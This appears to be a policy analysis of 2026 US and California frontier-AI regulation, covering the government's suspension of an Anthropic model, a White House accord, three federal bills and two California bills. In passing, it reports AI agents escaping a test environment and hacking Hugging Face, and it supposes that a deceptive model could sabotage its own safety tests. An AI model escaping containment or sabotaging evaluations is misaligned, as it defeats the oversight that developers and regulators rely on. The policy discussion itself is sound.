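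Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems about right for the most capable hacking models, since a developer would be reckless to launch one without consulting the government first. The description fits less capable models less well. On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had divided the June models in the same way before any official told it to. If officials were refusing permission for ordinary releases, one would expect to hear of a model kept off the market, but no such refusal had become public by mid-October.

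The system also differs from the ban in SB 1047 and from the European Commission's power to order a recall. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided whether a release was too risky. The Commission's power is set out in a published article of law and comes with a formal dialogue with the company. An American developer usually faces a lighter burden than under either of these, since it may hear nothing from the government, but it has much less protection when the government does act.

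### Speed, secrecy and fair process

The best argument for a power like the one Lutnick used is that officials can act quickly. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, while ordinary rule-making takes months. The department acted three days after Fable 5's release. If the Amazon technique had been a universal jailbreak, even three days would have been slow, and almost nobody would have wanted officials to wait for public comments while people used the model to attack hospitals.

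The government also has reasonable grounds for secrecy. If it published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry US officials most. Publishing a letter that described a working jailbreak in detail would help people use it.

These arguments support keeping some things secret for some time, but not hiding the whole framework. Officials could publish who must apply, how long each step takes and who makes the decision, and keep only the test questions classified. The arguments also don't justify withholding the reasons for the June order from Anthropic itself. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and it could have repaired the flaw sooner if officials had shown it exactly what worried them. Once the new classifier was working, officials could have published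 an account of the danger with little risk.

Because the June order came without reasons, some observers suspected that it was further punishment for Anthropic, whose models Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using in February. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the government was genuinely worried about models' hacking abilities, though it sent OpenAI a request and threatened Anthropic with prosecution. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to test. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could issue one by listing the technical features that make a model subject to control.

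Appeal was the weakest part of the process. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. It negotiated and resumed business in eighteen days, sooner than most lawsuits would be resolved. That was a fairly good outcome, but Anthropic had substantial resources and a large policy staff in regular contact with the White House. A smaller developer might run out of money before it could resolve its case.

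It is uncertain how much the restrictions improved safety. Restricting access to Mythos Preview had a measurable benefit, because partners used the time to find thousands of serious flaws. But flaws are easier to find than to repair, and Anthropic reported that repairs had become the bottleneck. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit from the eighteen days without Fable 5. Cyber defenders lost both models for most of that time, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. The United States government cannot switch that model off with an export order, so a delay mainly helps if defenders have the strongest American models and use the extra weeks.

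On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still let officials act within hours. For example, it could allow a two-week emergency order and require officials to show a judge their evidence, in private if necessary, before extending it. Under that rule the government would have had to defend the Fable 5 order by 26 June. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of writing open rules for all of them.

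## September to December 2026: audit pledges and bills for binding standards

By autumn 2026 the federal government had shown that it could stop a release with a private letter, but Congress had not set the requirements a model must meet before its developer may sell it. The White House responded to that summer's security incidents with another pledge. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of major AI companies and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

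Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to adopt controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems, submit to outside audits, and have an independent committee of its board review progress. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the White House pledges of 2023. Meta signed despite having refused to sign the European Code of Practice, which is tied to a law with fines.

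The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, after meeting the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
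| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls; try to convene the independent board committee |

None of this is compulsory, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received its first report two years later. The listed commitments don't oblige it to publish the report or to hold back a model that the auditor criticises, and the "minimum" standards are the company's own.

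The dates still improve on the 2023 pledges, because it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They also come a year before Illinois's audit rules begin. But six companies are hiring auditors in the same few weeks from a very small profession, so some may choose whoever is available.

The promise about oversight staff addresses a real problem. The New York Times reported that week, as Duball notes, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack of Hugging Face. An internal safety team can raise such concerns, but the managers it reports to can still ignore them.

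Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", but Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had written to the Senate asking for almost everything the accord leaves out. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. They also asked Congress to let states go further.

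### Three federal proposals

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, welcomed their bill as a first step. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* pointed out that the bill would not require developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

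The next bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the House draft that would stop states from regulating model development for three years. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. The July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The government would license outside verifiers to assess developers.

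The fines in that version could reach $1 million per violation per day. For the company with $900 million in annual revenue, a 90-day violation of the July bill could cost $90 million, a tenth of the year's revenue. Breaking California's SB 53 would cost the same company at most about ten hours' revenue per violation.

The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

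In the first days of December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy also published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

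| Subject | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must meet before release | No binding federal safety standard | Safety standards set by the government | The regulator's approval |
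| How the government stops a release | It blocks a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | It withholds approval |
| Internal use | Included in the risk reports that the July version required | Tested before it begins | The approval requirement applies to release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

SAFE, which goes furthest, would make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party, such as breaking into its servers. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models, limit how fast a developer's models improve, restrict what goes into developing them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as giving CAISI enough power to ban fully automated AI research.

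A bill lapses if it has not passed when a Congress ends, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The sponsors of these bills will have to introduce or reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats have more power but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and SAFE, the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, has one Republican sponsor.

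### One model under each bill

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, having used 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants its engineers to use the model from 15 March to write code for a successor, and it plans to start selling access on 1 June. In tests, the model breaks into well-defended simulated corporate networks in 30% of attempts. Assume also that each bill in turn is fully in force.

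**FRONTIER.** The engineers can start using the model internally on 15 March, since it doesn't have to meet any federal safety standard. If the revised bill keeps the July rules on risk reports, the company must cover this use in a risk report. An independent verifier assesses the company, and officials can block the model if they judge it dangerous enough. If they don't block it, it goes on sale on 1 June.

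Under **MONITOR**, the company can't sell the model until the regulator approves it. If officials need until 20 July, the launch is seven weeks late. But approval is a condition of release, so the engineers could apparently use the model throughout the review. By July they might have used the unapproved model to build much of its successor.

Under SAFE, government evaluators who already work at the company test the model before 15 March. If it fails the standard, perhaps because the company can't contain a model that hacks this well, the engineers have to wait, though CAISI might let them start on condition that a person checks every change to the successor's training code. The evaluators also test the model before it goes on sale, when the Commerce Secretary can block it. If the model later breaks into a supplier's computers, the developer can't escape liability by showing that nobody told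 it to.

Hashim and colleagues rightly call SAFE's delayed start the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other provisions would begin 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, and a model that finished training in March 2028 would face only the emergency power. Officials need time to write standards and hire evaluators, but a company could give them access to its models and test results long before the standards are ready, so Congress could require that access first.

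### California's AB 1 and SB 27

California lawmakers introduced their own package of AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. It includes safety standards, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and Encode AI are co-sponsoring the two most detailed bills, AB 1 and SB 27.

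AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, a reading of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

The lower threshold would close much of the gap shown by Kaplan's figures. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, so the bill would cover frontier models that now fall outside SB 53 because they are trained efficiently. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would also cover many mediocre models. Mowshowitz says that only the frontier companies would face meaningful restrictions. If so, the bill would do little to restrict developers of mediocre models, and the rules that separate them from the frontier companies will matter more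 than the threshold.

An evaluator who works inside the company can notice things that a yearly auditor would miss. Somebody with access to OpenAI's logs, for example, might have asked about its agents' earlier escapes before the agents hacked Hugging Face. Bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest American banks for similar reasons. But the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had missed some weaknesses and failed to make the bank fix others quickly enough. Embedded evaluators will likewise be of little use unless someone has the power and the will to act on their findings.

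SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, limits the pace of development itself. It would:

- cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to AI research and development;
- set minimum spending on safety and security;
- make a developer wait before using a new model for AI research;
- allow limits on how fast, or even how far, models' capabilities advance, with the government deciding when those limits move.

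Suppose the cap limits research to 25% of a company's chips, and the company has 400,000. It can use 100,000 for research. If it buys another 400,000 to serve customers, its research allowance doubles to 200,000. Better methods also loosen the cap. At the historical rate RAND cites, the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, so after sixteen months the original 100,000 chips would do the work of 400,000. A proportional cap therefore slows a company's progress but doesn't stop it at any particular level, which may be why the bill also provides for limits on capabilities.

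The cap would also affect companies unequally. A company with a huge number of paying users could do a lot of research within its 25%, while a research-heavy rival with few users would have to leave chips idle or rent them out. Companies would have a reason to describe experiments on live customers as customer service. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about these fractional caps.

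The waiting period may be the most useful of the four limits, because it gives evaluators time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one. Its burden is also easy to predict, since a 30-day wait delays that use by 30 days.

Mowshowitz endorses both bills and hopes AB 1 passes in similar form once legislators fix its technical problems. He says SB 27 could seriously slow progress, and that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised one or both bills, but this does not mean that their employers support them. Mowshowitz does not analyse SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

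As of 8 December, AB 1 and SB 27 had only been introduced. Under California's constitution, legislators cannot hear or act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which is 7 January for these two, unless three-quarters of a chamber votes to waive the rule. Newsom leaves office in early January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the two bills.

Congress could also override state rules. The House draft that would ban them for three years has still not been formally introduced, but it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes. SB 27 would be especially vulnerable because it regulates research itself. It would also face a harder interstate commerce challenge than SB 53, because it would slow work that affects customers everywhere rather than require a company to publish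 a plan.

### Why require approval before release?

Approval makes the most sense when a mistake is hard to reverse. Officials can suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers, as they did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights or repair a hospital's records after an attack. A fine or lawsuit comes too late to protect the victims, and even a very large developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

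Approval also changes who has to produce the evidence. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a release was unreasonable, using test results the developer controlled. An applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, and can't sell the model if its tests are poor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Maloy made a modest version of this argument when she said developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use.

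The United States already has something close to an approval system for the AI models that are best at hacking. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current approach. The choice in practice is therefore between approval under a statute and approval through private letters and phone calls. A statute can set out what every developer must submit, how long a decision takes and where to appeal.

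A weak statute could leave the public worse off than it is now. In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. This criticism is a reason to check which existing powers a bill would take away, as well as what oversight it promises.

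### Why limit internal use?

A model can be dangerous before customers get it, and a rule about release doesn't address that danger. The models that hacked Hugging Face in the summer were still in internal testing. A company can also use an unreleased model to write its security software, run its experiments and design its next model. If the model has a hidden flaw or behaves deceptively, it could pass the problem on to its successor or sabotage the tests meant to find it. By the time the company applies to sell anything, it may have relied on the model for months.

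Outsiders also know least about a model while it is used only internally. Customers and independent researchers can examine a released model, but only the developer's staff and the people it invites can see an unreleased one. A milder measure than SB 27 would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then have some evidence for setting a cap, but the way research is done could change greatly during a year of collecting reports.

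A rule requiring tests before internal use would not by itself have prevented the hack of Hugging Face, because the models escaped during a test. Evaluators have to give a model the chance to do dangerous things in order to measure whether it can. The rule also has to cover how companies contain models during tests, including whether the test machines can reach the internet, because requiring more tests could otherwise lead to more escapes.

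Such rules also affect much of a company's ordinary work. A release happens on a particular day, but engineers constantly try out intermediate versions of a model. Requiring clearance for every version would almost stop research, while requiring it only for the final version would let a company do most of its work with the one just before it. A workable rule might apply whenever a model gets access to the company's code or computing clusters outside a sealed test environment, since that is when it can do serious damage.

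### Can the government do the work?

Approval needs people who can judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for federal oversight, warned that a requirement to pass an assessment would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The July FRONTIER Act gave its new office many other jobs. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, these include licensing the verifiers, writing the rules for their reports, reviewing the thresholds, reading confidential incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

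By a rough estimate, the testing itself looks manageable. American developers recently released about six frontier models in three months. If each needs one assessment before internal use and another before sale, assessors would have to complete twelve every thirteen weeks. If each assessment takes ten people four weeks, an average of about 3.7 would be under way at a time, requiring around 37 staff. The European AI Office's evaluation unit had about that many in August. Rules that covered hundreds of models would require far more staff, so a low compute threshold only works if officials can quickly screen out most of the models above it.

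SAFE would have government employees do this work, while the other two bills would rely on independent organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. The Institute for Security and Technology noted, however, that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Its argument is persuasive for now, because a market with so few customers has little competition and a verifier that fails its largest client may not get another contract. But the government would have difficulty matching the salaries that developers can offer the same specialists.

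Under MONITOR, an understaffed office would build up a backlog that keeps safe models off the market. Congress could make approval automatic after, say, 45 days, but any dangerous model the office didn't review in time would then be approved. FRONTIER avoids the backlog by letting releases go ahead unless someone objects, with the risk that nobody reviews a dangerous model in time.

Companies also object to what officials and verifiers would see. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying that the June draft's audits and data-sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets". The objection is stronger against SAFE and AB 1, because someone who works inside a company will learn much more than someone who reads its reports. Secrecy duties and a ban on joining a competitor for a year or two would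 help, although the ban would make recruiting harder.

### Political misuse

SAFE would give the power to block a model to the Commerce Secretary, the official who suspended Fable 5 without explaining the danger. A president could use that power to punish a company that criticised him or refused a military contract, or to help a friendly competitor. Evaluators inside every frontier company would also keep the administration informed of each company's plans.

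The present system already carries these risks, with fewer protections. A secretary who must apply a published standard, give written reasons and defend them before a judge has less room for favouritism than one who can send a private letter. Jacobs' office promises due process in SAFE. The quality of that process will depend on how soon a court can hear an appeal, because a developer that wins after a year has still lost most of its product's commercial life.

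A court can review an official's decision to block a release, but it is harder to challenge an official who withholds approval by repeatedly asking for more tests, because that official has not refused anything. MONITOR therefore needs firm deadlines more than the other two do, even though deadlines carry a risk.

### Foreign competitors

American law can bind foreign companies that sell in the United States, and the July FRONTIER Act defined developers broadly enough to include them. But American law can't stop a developer in China from training a model or publishing its weights. Because Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are so close to American ones in capability, a slow review could leave American customers with worse tools than some attackers have.

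How much ground American developers lose depends on what the law delays. If every American model waits seven weeks for approval to go on sale, customers get each one seven weeks later, but the developers keep working and their technical lead stays the same. A limit on research that slows them by 20% would put them about two and a half months further behind their original schedule every year, and a short lead could disappear. SB 27 therefore needs a stronger justification than MONITOR, or an agreement under which other countries slow down too. Its supporters can answer that winning a race to build systems nobody can control would be worth very little, but slowing American companies does not make Chinese companies' systems safer.

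### Weak measures of danger

All these proposals depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the example, the model broke into 30% of the simulated networks. A regulator would have to decide whether to set the limit at, say, 10% or 50%, and whether the simulation resembles a real company with staff who respond to alarms.

Test errors matter more when an approval depends on the result. Suppose 5 out of 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The test would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. About 70% of the models it stopped would be safe, and one dangerous model would still get through. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous models are rare and tests are imperfect.

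That is a good argument against letting one test decide whether a model is released. A failed test could lead to a second, more careful one, or to a limited release to selected customers while the developer repairs its safeguards. The argument is weaker against requiring approval at all, because companies already make the same decision with the same tests, and they lose money by waiting.

Limits on how fast capabilities grow are harder to defend on this ground, because officials would have to measure that growth, and a developer could choose which benchmarks to improve on or hold back a model's score. METR could not settle a related question even with deep access to Anthropic. SB 27's limits on computing and spending are cruder, but an inspector can check compliance against electricity bills, chip logs and accounts.
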